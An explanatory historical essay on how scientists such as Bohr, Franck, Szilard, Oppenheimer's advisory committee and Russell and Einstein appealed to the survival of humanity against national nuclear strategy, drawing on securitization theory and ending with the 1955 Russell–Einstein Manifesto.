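# Pugwash and scientists' appeals to common humanity against national nuclear strategy

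## Nuclear strategy and the difference between national and species-level appeals

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and how to keep governments from using them. They began in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, and grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955. In the manifesto, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Scientists had been making similar arguments to governments since 1944, a year before the first atomic explosion.

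A common-humanity appeal is an argument for protecting the human species, rather than a nation or bloc, from danger. National strategy is a state's plan for using or threatening to use its forces to protect its own security and interests. The two can lead to the same policy, but often they have not. Much of the history of Pugwash concerns scientists who argued on behalf of the species but needed decisions from officials whose job was to protect a state.

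### Bombs, deterrence and arms control

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Its yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 yielded about 15 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat fuel in which forms of hydrogen fuse, and its yield can reach megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. The United States carried out the first full-scale test in the Pacific in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One fission bomb could wreck a city, while a few hundred hydrogen bombs could wreck a large country and drop radioactive fallout on its neighbours, including neutral ones.

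"Danger to humanity" can mean that everyone dies, or that so many people die and so much collapses that civilisation never recovers. Extinction is harder to establish, and Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, relies mainly on the danger of collapse. The paper argues that a war large enough to cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, could end advanced civilisation for good.

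Governments concluded from the same physics that they should rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation", partly because bombs cost less than matching the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union tested hydrogen weapons in 1953 and 1955 and an intercontinental missile in 1957, and it built its own force to deter the United States.

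By the late 1960s each side had missiles in hardened silos and submarines, too many and too well protected for the other to destroy in one strike. This produced mutual assured destruction, a condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither government fully embraced this condition as a doctrine. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, used "assured destruction" to judge how many weapons were enough. Meanwhile, military planners in both countries kept preparing to fight a nuclear war and, if possible, to come out ahead.

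Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, which may leave deterrence in place. Some of these limits exist to protect strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Disarmament means reducing weapons towards zero. People who want disarmament often support arms control as a step on the way, but the strategic reasoning behind the two can conflict. If two rivals hold 10,000 warheads each, a government that hides 20 from inspectors gains almost nothing, but if both have promised to hold none, the same 20 give it a monopoly. A strategist can therefore consistently favour a ceiling and oppose abolition, while an abolitionist can reply that a well-managed ceiling makes an intolerable danger permanent.

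### Security for a nation and security for the species

In international relations theory, securitization means presenting something as a threat to survival so that people accept extraordinary measures. Ole Wæver developed the idea in the late 1980s. As Vuori describes it in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a speaker names something valuable, names a threat to its existence, and asks a particular audience to permit steps that it would otherwise refuse. The attempt can always fail, or it can succeed with the wrong audience. The leader of a movement may convince thousands of people that an issue is one of survival without changing its official status, because the people who give moral support are not always the people who can grant powers. This is the central difficulty for scientists who have a manifesto but hold no office.

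Early work on securitization dealt mostly with states and similar groups, which readily treat each other as threats. It was harder to find an audience for arguments on behalf of the whole international system. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) examined the levels in between and introduced macrosecuritization, a security argument about something larger than any one state. They proposed four examples, which Vuori lists as the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "Global War on Terror".

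Two of those four, the Cold War argument and the anti-nuclear argument, concern the same arsenals. In the Cold War argument, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life fit for everyone, with its bombs as part of the defence. In the anti-nuclear argument, the bombs themselves were the threat. An appeal to common humanity therefore has to put the survival of people on both sides ahead of victory for either, not just use universal language.

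Species-level appeals also have a legal disadvantage. Declaring a national emergency ordinarily gives officials powers under a state's law, whereas Vuori observes that declaring a global emergency mostly records that a threat exists and is serious. Anti-nuclear campaigners have also tended to present the remedy as a surrender of sovereignty, which would require those with the power to act to give up some of it. Vuori finds that campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did better with a more modest argument that focused on the suffering of individual people, although no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

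The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so rarely take extraordinary action for humankind. His dissertation contrasts humanity securitization, which aims to protect humankind, with national securitization, which aims to protect the nation. No world authority can act for the species, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears argues that when they are rivals, their fear of each other usually outweighs their fear of the common danger, and national securitization prevails. He expected the result to depend on how stable the distribution of power was, which domestic groups influenced the state, and what leaders believed about the threat. He tested this on the attempt to place atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

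Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the issues on which the great powers had agreed that a threat required extraordinary action. He counted climate change and the prohibition of nuclear weapons among those on which they had not. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a memorial essay by a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs with the successes, given that the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great-power cooperation. With so few cases, reclassifying or adding one or two changes how strong the pattern looks.

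Rivalry may also be only part of the explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, adds the effect of time. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, its author's online summary, points out that people disagreed at first about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity at all. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, social arrangements that had grown up around the weapons made them hard to give up. Each generation since then has enjoyed most of the benefit of deterrence, through fewer major wars, and has passed much of the expected harm to later ones.

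The national and species-level views can both seem reasonable to the people who hold them because they cover different time spans. Suppose that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given year, independently of other years. A leader who serves for four years then has a 96 percent chance (0.99⁴) of leaving office without a nuclear war, but the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1 percent is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. A defender of deterrence can answer that the risk is much lower, that it falls as rivals learn to manage crises, or that a world without nuclear weapons would have more conventional wars between great powers. But any constant risk above zero makes nuclear war nearly certain if deterrence has to last indefinitely, and this matters far more to someone who counts future generations than to someone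 who answers to present voters.

The main objection to species-level security arguments concerns who gets to make them. In *Existential security*, a direct reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that no one speaks for "humanity", that powerful groups have in the past decided who counted as fully human, and that the habits of national security policy (secrecy, emergency powers, an enemy) may carry over into appeals to humanity's security. Whoever defines the danger to everyone also claims the right to choose the remedy for everyone, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Soviet diplomats made a similar complaint in 1946 about the American plan for atomic control, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspection was working.

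Sears acknowledged the strength of this objection. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield reproduces, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between communities. The objection applies most strongly to states that appeal to common survival, because they can impose a remedy. It applies less to a group of scientists who can only ask, though it still matters which countries they come from and who invited them. The objection does not reduce the physical danger of a hydrogen bomb, which is just as destructive if the government warning against it is self-interested.

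### Absorption and the routes into government

Sears defined failure by results, so that a macrosecuritization fails when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. This makes it hard to classify a government that does much of what the scientists asked but gives its own reasons. Absorption occurs when a government adopts a proposal that came from an appeal to common humanity but justifies it by national strategy. For example, scientists in two rival states might call for an end to the building of long-range missiles because a war fought with them could destroy humankind. One government might then negotiate a ceiling on missiles and tell its parliament that the ceiling saves money and preserves the country's lead.

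Whether absorption counts as a defeat is debatable. Lewis-Jones holds that the species will be secure only if states define its security as their own national interest, since a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the state along with everything else. On that view, absorption is how such appeals succeed. But a policy that rests on national advantage lasts only as long as the advantage does. In the invented case, a later government that expected to win a missile race would no longer have a reason to keep the ceiling. Absorption also favours requests that are compatible with deterrence, such as a ceiling or a test ban, over the abolition of nuclear weapons.

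A proposal also has to reach governments. Scientists can publish it, press it as official advisers, or discuss it privately with their counterparts abroad and report home. Such private discussion is called track two diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between citizens of rival states who have access to their governments. (Official negotiation is track one.) The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, when participants in Pugwash had been doing it for more than twenty years. Without access to their governments, participants may learn a great deal from one another, but they cannot pass it on to ministers.

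### Four questions, and the difficulty of proving influence

Appeals that look alike on paper have met very different fates, and four questions bring out where they differ:

1. *Who, according to the scientists, was in danger?* The answer may be the species, but it may also be civilisation, or one country with the species added for emphasis.
2. *What did they ask for?* A government can grant a limit on testing and keep its strategy. It cannot do so if the request is for world government.
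3. *Who carried the request to a government?* A presidential adviser and a signatory of an open letter reach different audiences.
4. *On what grounds did the government act or refuse?* This is where absorption becomes visible, if the records exist.

The fourth is the hardest to answer, because the reasons a government gives in public may not be the ones it acted on. A president may speak of humankind at a signing ceremony after months of discussing relative numbers of missiles. Minutes and internal memoranda are better evidence than speeches, but governments keep them secret for decades. Soviet archives opened only after 1991, and only in part. Unofficial talks leave even fewer records, since people speak freely in them partly because nobody will publish what they say.

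Much of the remaining evidence comes from participants. They know things that no file contains, but they spent years on these meetings and have a strong motive to believe that the meetings mattered. Officials may understate the meetings' influence, because a minister gains little by admitting that a foreign physicist changed his mind. Historians tend to write about the talks that preceded a treaty and pass over the many that did not, which makes the method look more effective than it was.

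Even a complete archive would not settle how much difference an actor made compared with what would have happened otherwise. A treaty can follow a war scare, a tight budget, public anger over fallout, better instruments for detecting violations and a change of leader, all within a couple of years. The same scientist may have sat on an official advisory committee and attended unofficial meetings abroad, so an idea in his memorandum could have come from either. The most persuasive evidence is a document from before the decision in which an official takes up an idea that his government had lacked or rejected, and says where he got it. Such a document shows that the idea reached the government from that source, but the official's own staff might have produced the same idea six months later. In that case the scientists changed the date of a policy and perhaps its wording, which can matter a good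 deal when a negotiation has only a few months to succeed.

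## Scientists' appeals before 1955

### Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out the quantum theory of the atom in 1913, made the case for international control of atomic weapons to two heads of government before any atomic bomb existed. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in London how far British and American work on the bomb had progressed, and joined the project as part of the British team. Aaserud describes what he did next in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*.

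Early in 1944, after some weeks at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists were designing the bomb, Bohr wrote to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the work. He argued that secrecy could only delay other industrial countries in building their own bombs, because physicists everywhere knew the underlying science and the project kept finding easier ways to make the materials. If the Soviet Union first learned of the bomb from its use, the trust built up in the wartime alliance would be lost, along with the chance of negotiating controls. Bohr therefore wanted the British and American governments to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb existed before they used it. He also thought that countries that had to cooperate over the bomb might come to cooperate over much else.

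In a July 1944 memorandum, quoted in his *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". In another, from March 1945, he envisaged openness that extended to universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones.

Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and presidential adviser. Frankfurter reported that the president was impressed and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill so. Bohr's interview with Churchill, on 16 May 1944, went very badly. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr would fail because of his "inarticulate whisper". Churchill, who was preparing the Normandy landings, spent much of the time talking to his science adviser instead of Bohr.

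Six days later Bohr (1944) tried again in the *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. He praised the lead that "the two great free nations" had won and hoped that statesmen could turn it to lasting advantage for freedom and world security. The phrase "all mankind" appears only at the end. The letter never mentions the Soviet Union, so Churchill could have read all of it without finding the proposal.

Roosevelt was warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. The two leaders settled it in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project with a view to international control. They agreed to keep the project in the utmost secrecy, to consider using the bomb against Japan, and to go on collaborating after the war. They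 also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote separately that Bohr ought to be confined. Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist and old colleague, had written to Bohr inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr had drafted his refusal with the British secret service, but the contact still counted against him.

Bohr had predicted an arms race, and in the aide-mémoire both men neither disputed the prediction nor said how they would deal with it. They also rejected something broader than he had proposed, since he wanted to inform an ally and they wrote of informing the world. They wanted to keep the lead and stop leaks, which were national aims, or at most Anglo-American ones. Soviet agents were already reporting from inside the project, so the secrecy protected less than the two leaders believed. Even so, Bohr's plan might not have worked.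 Stalin might have taken an early offer as a sign of good faith, or he might have accepted the information and carried on building.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the following spring Germany was beaten and the bomb was nearly ready. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, another part of the project, a committee of seven under the German-born physicist James Franck wrote a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The committee included Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) is dated 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion.

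The Franck Report began by warning that science, which had often supplied protection against the weapons it made possible, could not promise any against nuclear weapons. It argued that secrecy would not protect the United States, because the basic facts were common knowledge and Russian physicists could retrace the American steps within a few years. Nor could the United States count on cornering the uranium supply, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and it would be rash to assume there was no ore under it. American industry could build more and better bombs than any other country's, but a larger stock would not stop a surprise attack, and a rival who expected to be outnumbered would be all the more tempted to strike first.

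American geography increased the danger. The committee estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton might destroy more than ten square miles of a city. An attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could hope to destroy 500 square miles or more, and could easily choose a hundred American targets of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the country. Unless it scattered its cities and factories across the continent, the United States could be safe only through an international agreement.

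The committee then turned to the use of the bomb against Japan. It argued that every great power had cities to lose, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement, and a surprise attack would increase that mistrust. Other countries would hardly believe that the United States wanted the bomb abolished if it had built the weapon in secret and suddenly used it. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. After that, the United States might still use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

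The committee then supposed that control was out of reach, and here it came close to ordinary strategy. If a race was coming anyway, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race early. Other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Meanwhile the United States was about to learn how to make bomb material from thorium and could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. "Thus it is to our interest to delay," they wrote, and they called this point independent of any humanitarian considerations. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast was a good one.)

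Both branches of the committee's argument were about American safety. The committee wrote of mankind and of "total mutual destruction", but its members described living with a vision of Pearl Harbor repeated a thousandfold in American cities. They did not claim that the species might die out, and they thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack. In their last sentence, they based the case for control on its importance to "our country". The recommendations would still stand without the references to humanity. Some of this emphasis on the United States was surely tact, since Stimson's job was to defend the country. The emphasis also matched the physics of 1945, when nobody could show that a few fission bombs endangered everyone.

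Franck took the report to Washington and left it with Stimson's office. Within days, a panel of four project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The government went ahead with military use on the basis of this advice.

The public did not see the report until May 1946, and then only in part. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the original with the version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Rabinowitch had helped to found. Army censors had removed the sentence that made international agreement the paramount objective. They had also blacked out a sentence expressing fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein, who deciphered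 it, had slight doubt about one word. The published version also lacked a more hard-headed passage about delaying the race until the thorium stage, although that passage was not on the censors' list.

Szilard meanwhile tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July 1945, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition that was shorter and more openly moral. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. It warned that the nation which first used these forces for destruction might open an era of devastation, with American cities, like all others, in constant danger. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and the army held it until 1 August, when it reached Stimson's office. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference, and there is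 no sign that he saw it before Hiroshima. The petition stayed classified for more than a decade.

### The campaign for international control

The bombing of Hiroshima made atomic weapons a public issue, and by the end of 1945 Manhattan Project scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that pacifist internationalists among them competed with pragmatists whose main concern was control of atomic energy. It argues that both fear of war and ideas about scientific freedom drove the campaign.

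For a few months governments moved surprisingly fast. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy in December 1945. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer led the committee's consultants, who produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

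The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. Inspectors who only policed other people's plants would not know enough to recognise a new danger, and a country could always claim that a suspicious plant was for peaceful use. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every dangerous activity itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement relied on openness and shared security rather than immediate punishment, so the plan depended on Soviet cooperation.

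Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an online essay on the episode, quotes his opening words to the United Nations in June 1946: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," where "quick" means living. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators to the plan and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union depended on that veto because it was easily outvoted in the United Nations of 1946. Baruch kept the scientists' reasons but changed the terms, which was nearly the reverse of absorption.

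A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing stocks first, and working out controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories under the American plan while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy the only bombs in existence with no means of checking what was happening inside the Soviet Union. The American plan won a majority in the commission at the end of 1946, without Soviet support, and went no further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what later writers have taken from these years, cites the judgement that a proposal which locks in one nation's lead cannot be expected to look fair to its rivals. Some of the scientists agreed. In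 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a group at the Brookhaven laboratory complained that American negotiators had offered the plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, though the group still defended the original Acheson–Lilienthal proposals.

Sears blamed the failure on national securitization, whereas *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* puts more weight on how long leaders took to agree about the danger. Scholars of technology call this pattern the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control while its harms are still uncertain and has become hard to control by the time they are clear.

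In 1946 the negotiators quarrelled over who would disarm first and who could veto a punishment, which are the worries of people who expect to be cheated. This favours Sears's account over the other, because if doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle, they should have quarrelled over how bad the bomb was. Lock-in in the strict sense can hardly explain the first refusal, because in mid-1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs, the Soviet Union had none, and no alliance yet depended on them.

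Doubt still matters to the explanation, because a leader only half convinced of a danger to humanity, as Truman was, has little reason to risk trusting a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it, and find that Washington had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers a third account, in which officials in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone. This might explain why the talks could drag on for years without anyone treating them as urgent, but not why they stalled on those particular points.

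### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Lock-in explains more of what happened three years later. By the autumn of 1949 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, and the United States had a large and growing stockpile. On 29 and 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), nine scientists and engineers who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", at top speed. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and one member was absent.

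The first part of their report calls for more production of bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so these men were not asking for disarmament. None of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme for the Super, even though they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They were troubled that the design had no upper limit. Once a fission bomb had ignited the heavy hydrogen, adding more of this cheap fuel would make a bigger explosion, and only the means of delivery would restrict its size. Such a weapon was of little use except against whole populations.

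The members disagreed over how to refuse. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage and that the United States should never build the weapon. They added that reasonable people everywhere would see it as an intolerable threat to the future of the human race, so owning it would damage America's standing. They also argued that if the Russians built and used a Super, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

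Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the Super in stronger language than the majority but proposed a weaker commitment. They called it a danger to humanity as a whole and "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and they wanted the president to tell the world that developing it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever anyone else did. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge, and the Atomic Energy Commission understood them to be making American restraint conditional on a Soviet promise. Fermi and Rabi thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from afar.

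The Commission's advice to Truman then dropped most of the language about humanity. Lilienthal (1949), by now its chairman, sent the president a memorandum entitled *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. All five commissioners accepted a set of technical premises, including that about ten of the bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent, but they split three to two on what to advise. Lilienthal and two others advised against development at that time, arguing that it did not fit the country's programme for peace or its long-term security. Only four years after Hiroshima, Lilienthal also described a form of lock-in, writing that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems and that the Super would deepen the illusion.

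Gordon Dean, one of the two who disagreed, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and to build the weapon if that failed. He thought renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a possible monopoly and shake America's friends in Western Europe, while a bomb that could obliterate Moscow might deter an attack. Dean had accepted the same premises as Lilienthal, so the split in this case was over how best to protect the United States from the Soviet Union, not over the physical danger. That is good evidence for Sears, although the premise about the atmosphere was only a possibility and proved too pessimistic. Later atmospheric tests released more than 400 megatons, and the fallout caused cancers but came nowhere near ending human life.

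Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) justified it by his duty as commander in chief to see that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor". He directed the Commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not answer the claim that the weapon endangered the human race. On the same day he ordered a review of American strategy in light of the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had or might soon have. *NSC 68*, the resulting policy paper, quotes this order at the beginning.

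The committee had misjudged how soon the Russians might build a Super, which mattered to him. The majority thought it far from certain that they would have one within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of a weapons laboratory, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice had been basically correct. The committee's argument about reprisals does not depend on when the Russians succeeded. If American fission bombs could already devastate the Soviet Union, a Soviet Super would not have left the United States defenceless, though it might have frightened America's allies, as Dean argued.

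### Bohr's letter to the United Nations

Bohr had continued to meet statesmen in private, and in 1948 he gave the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, a long memorandum. On 9 June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations that quoted his secret memoranda and described his wartime efforts. He wrote that civilisation was in danger and that great powers might soon be able to annihilate the populations of large areas and make parts of the earth temporarily uninhabitable. His proposed remedy had changed little since 1944. He asked for an "open world" in which all countries could learn about each other's conditions and military preparations, and he suggested that the countries that had pioneered atomic energy should make the first offer.

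Under a simple ban, closed societies would have had little reason to trust each other's promises not to build bombs, since neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word. Openness would have addressed this problem, but it would have demanded more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. The United States already published a great deal, whereas the Soviet government relied on secrecy to hide how few bombs it had. No great power took up the proposal, and North Korea invaded the South sixteen days after it was made.

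In the same year, supporters of the Stockholm Appeal, a Soviet-backed petition to outlaw atomic weapons, asked Bohr to join them. Aaserud records that Bohr strongly objected, insisting that any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information. He held to this position in 1955, when he decided not to sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

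## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955

### The Bikini test and "Man's Peril"

Bohr's open letter of 1950 had warned of weapons that might make parts of the earth uninhabitable for a time. Newspaper readers learned what this could mean after 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, three times what the designers had expected, according to the notes to McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), an edition of a broadcast by Russell. Bravo produced a fireball four miles across, exposed more than 200 Marshall Islanders to radiation, and remains the largest American test. Radioactive ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. One of its 23 crewmen later died, and the Japanese government ordered tons of fish destroyed. The US Atomic Energy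 Commission played down the damage and refused to reveal what the fallout contained.

Joseph Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, described how he uncovered part of the secret. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London, had left the Manhattan Project before the war ended. He met Russell in April 1954 on a BBC television programme about the test. His later analysis of the ash showed that the bomb had three stages: the usual fission and fusion, then the splitting of a uranium casing by fast neutrons. The casing added power and, because splitting uranium leaves highly radioactive fragments, produced most of the fallout. Rotblat passed his findings to Russell, who grew increasingly alarmed.

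In the late 1940s, Russell had advocated threatening the Soviet Union with preventive war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, as Geoffrey Roberts recalls in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). Historians still argue over how far he would have gone. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (Bone 2001) traces the slow change in his outlook to the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Both before and after this change, he thought that war would end only under a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. A threat might have brought about such a government with consequences he could accept while the United States alone had the bomb, but once both sides had it, the same threat risked the catastrophe he wanted to prevent.

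In 1954 the BBC offered Russell a talk on the hydrogen bomb, then proposed to pair him with a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister so that listeners could hear three generations. Russell replied that he had in mind "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and would not take part in a stunt. He spoke alone on 23 December, straight after the nine o'clock news, to between six and seven million people. *Television and Radio* (1954), a review in The Spectator, described the talk as far more disturbing than *1984*.

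Most of the broadcast survives in the manifesto, but Russell later dropped its one practical scheme. He had wanted neutral governments to appoint a commission of neutral experts to report on what a hydrogen bomb war would do to the combatants and to everyone else. The commission's sponsors would then invite every great power to state whether it agreed with the report. Russell compared the two blocs to duellists who both fear death but cannot admit it without looking like cowards. Only friends of both men could suggest a settlement that each might accept at the same moment, and he wanted the neutral governments to act as those friends.

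### Drafts, signatures and refusals

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate in chemistry and a member of the French Communist Party, was among the many people who wrote to Russell after the broadcast. He was president of the World Peace Council, which had run the Stockholm Appeal, and of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which many Western scientists also regarded as pro-Soviet. Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference of scientists to draw up a warning. Russell preferred a statement by a few very eminent people, because a conference would face visa problems and then disagreements that would blur its message. He insisted that the signatories should not all share the same politics. Einstein agreed, and suggested that "politically tinged people like Joliot" could sign if people from the other camp balanced them.

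Russell wrote the statement by revising a typescript of "Man's Peril". He added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as a first step, although he had often argued that such an agreement would be worthless in a war. According to Bone, Russell admitted to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had done this "to conciliate Communist opinion". Russell had also been urging the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to sponsor the neutral commission, but India had backed away in late March. After Russell met Eric Burhop, a London physicist who acted for Joliot-Curie, a call for a conference of scientists replaced the commission in the draft.

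The draft, dated 5 April 1955, went to Einstein and seventeen others. Einstein replied on 11 April. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* quotes his letter: "I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement." Einstein died a week later. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and thought his plan was finished, until he found Einstein's letter at his hotel. After Einstein's death, Russell could not change the substance of the text and keep the signature.

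Several scientists who declined to sign objected more to the other signatories than to the argument. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he disliked Communists from democratic countries, though he did not object to those from communist ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn wrote that the eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, feared that signing beside so many Communists would damage an appeal that he and the physicist Max Born were preparing. Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, also declined, though Russell had quoted his warning about fallout in the broadcast. Russell called Adrian's refusal his "most personal disappointment".

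Russell also failed to get signatures from the Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists he had approached. Roberts, in Kraft and Sachse, reports from Soviet archives that the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn drafted a reply to Russell's invitation and submitted it to the Communist Party leadership on 25 June. Skobeltsyn agreed that war was no longer admissible as a way of settling disputes, but he wanted the proposed signatories to meet and agree on a new text. The leadership approved his letter, which Roberts thinks is probably the closest Moscow came to an official position on the manifesto. Einstein had been dead for two months by then, so accepting the proposal would have meant losing his signature.

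Joliot-Curie kept asking for amendments until the night before publication, when his representative signed in return for footnotes. Born had worried about appearing beside Joliot-Curie and the British physicist Cecil Powell, whom he took to be known Communists. Russell mistook this for a refusal and at first left Born's name off the list. The other signatories were Muller, Rotblat, the American physicist Percy Bridgman, the American chemist Linus Pauling, the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. Of the eleven signatories, including Russell and Einstein, only Infeld lived in a communist country. The list included both a Communist and an anti-Communist, but it was much less balanced than Russell had wanted.

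Russell released the statement on Saturday 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He expected little interest and first booked a small room, but ended up filling the largest. Rotblat, the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project, chaired the meeting because Russell feared technical questions.

### From membership of a species to the end of war

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) starts from the premise that everyone's losses count. The signatories speak as members of "the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt" and ask readers to set aside their feelings about Communism while they consider the danger. Someone who counts only their own bloc's losses might still consider a war that killed two billion people a victory if the right side had more survivors. The manifesto's premise rules out that conclusion before any discussion of bombs.

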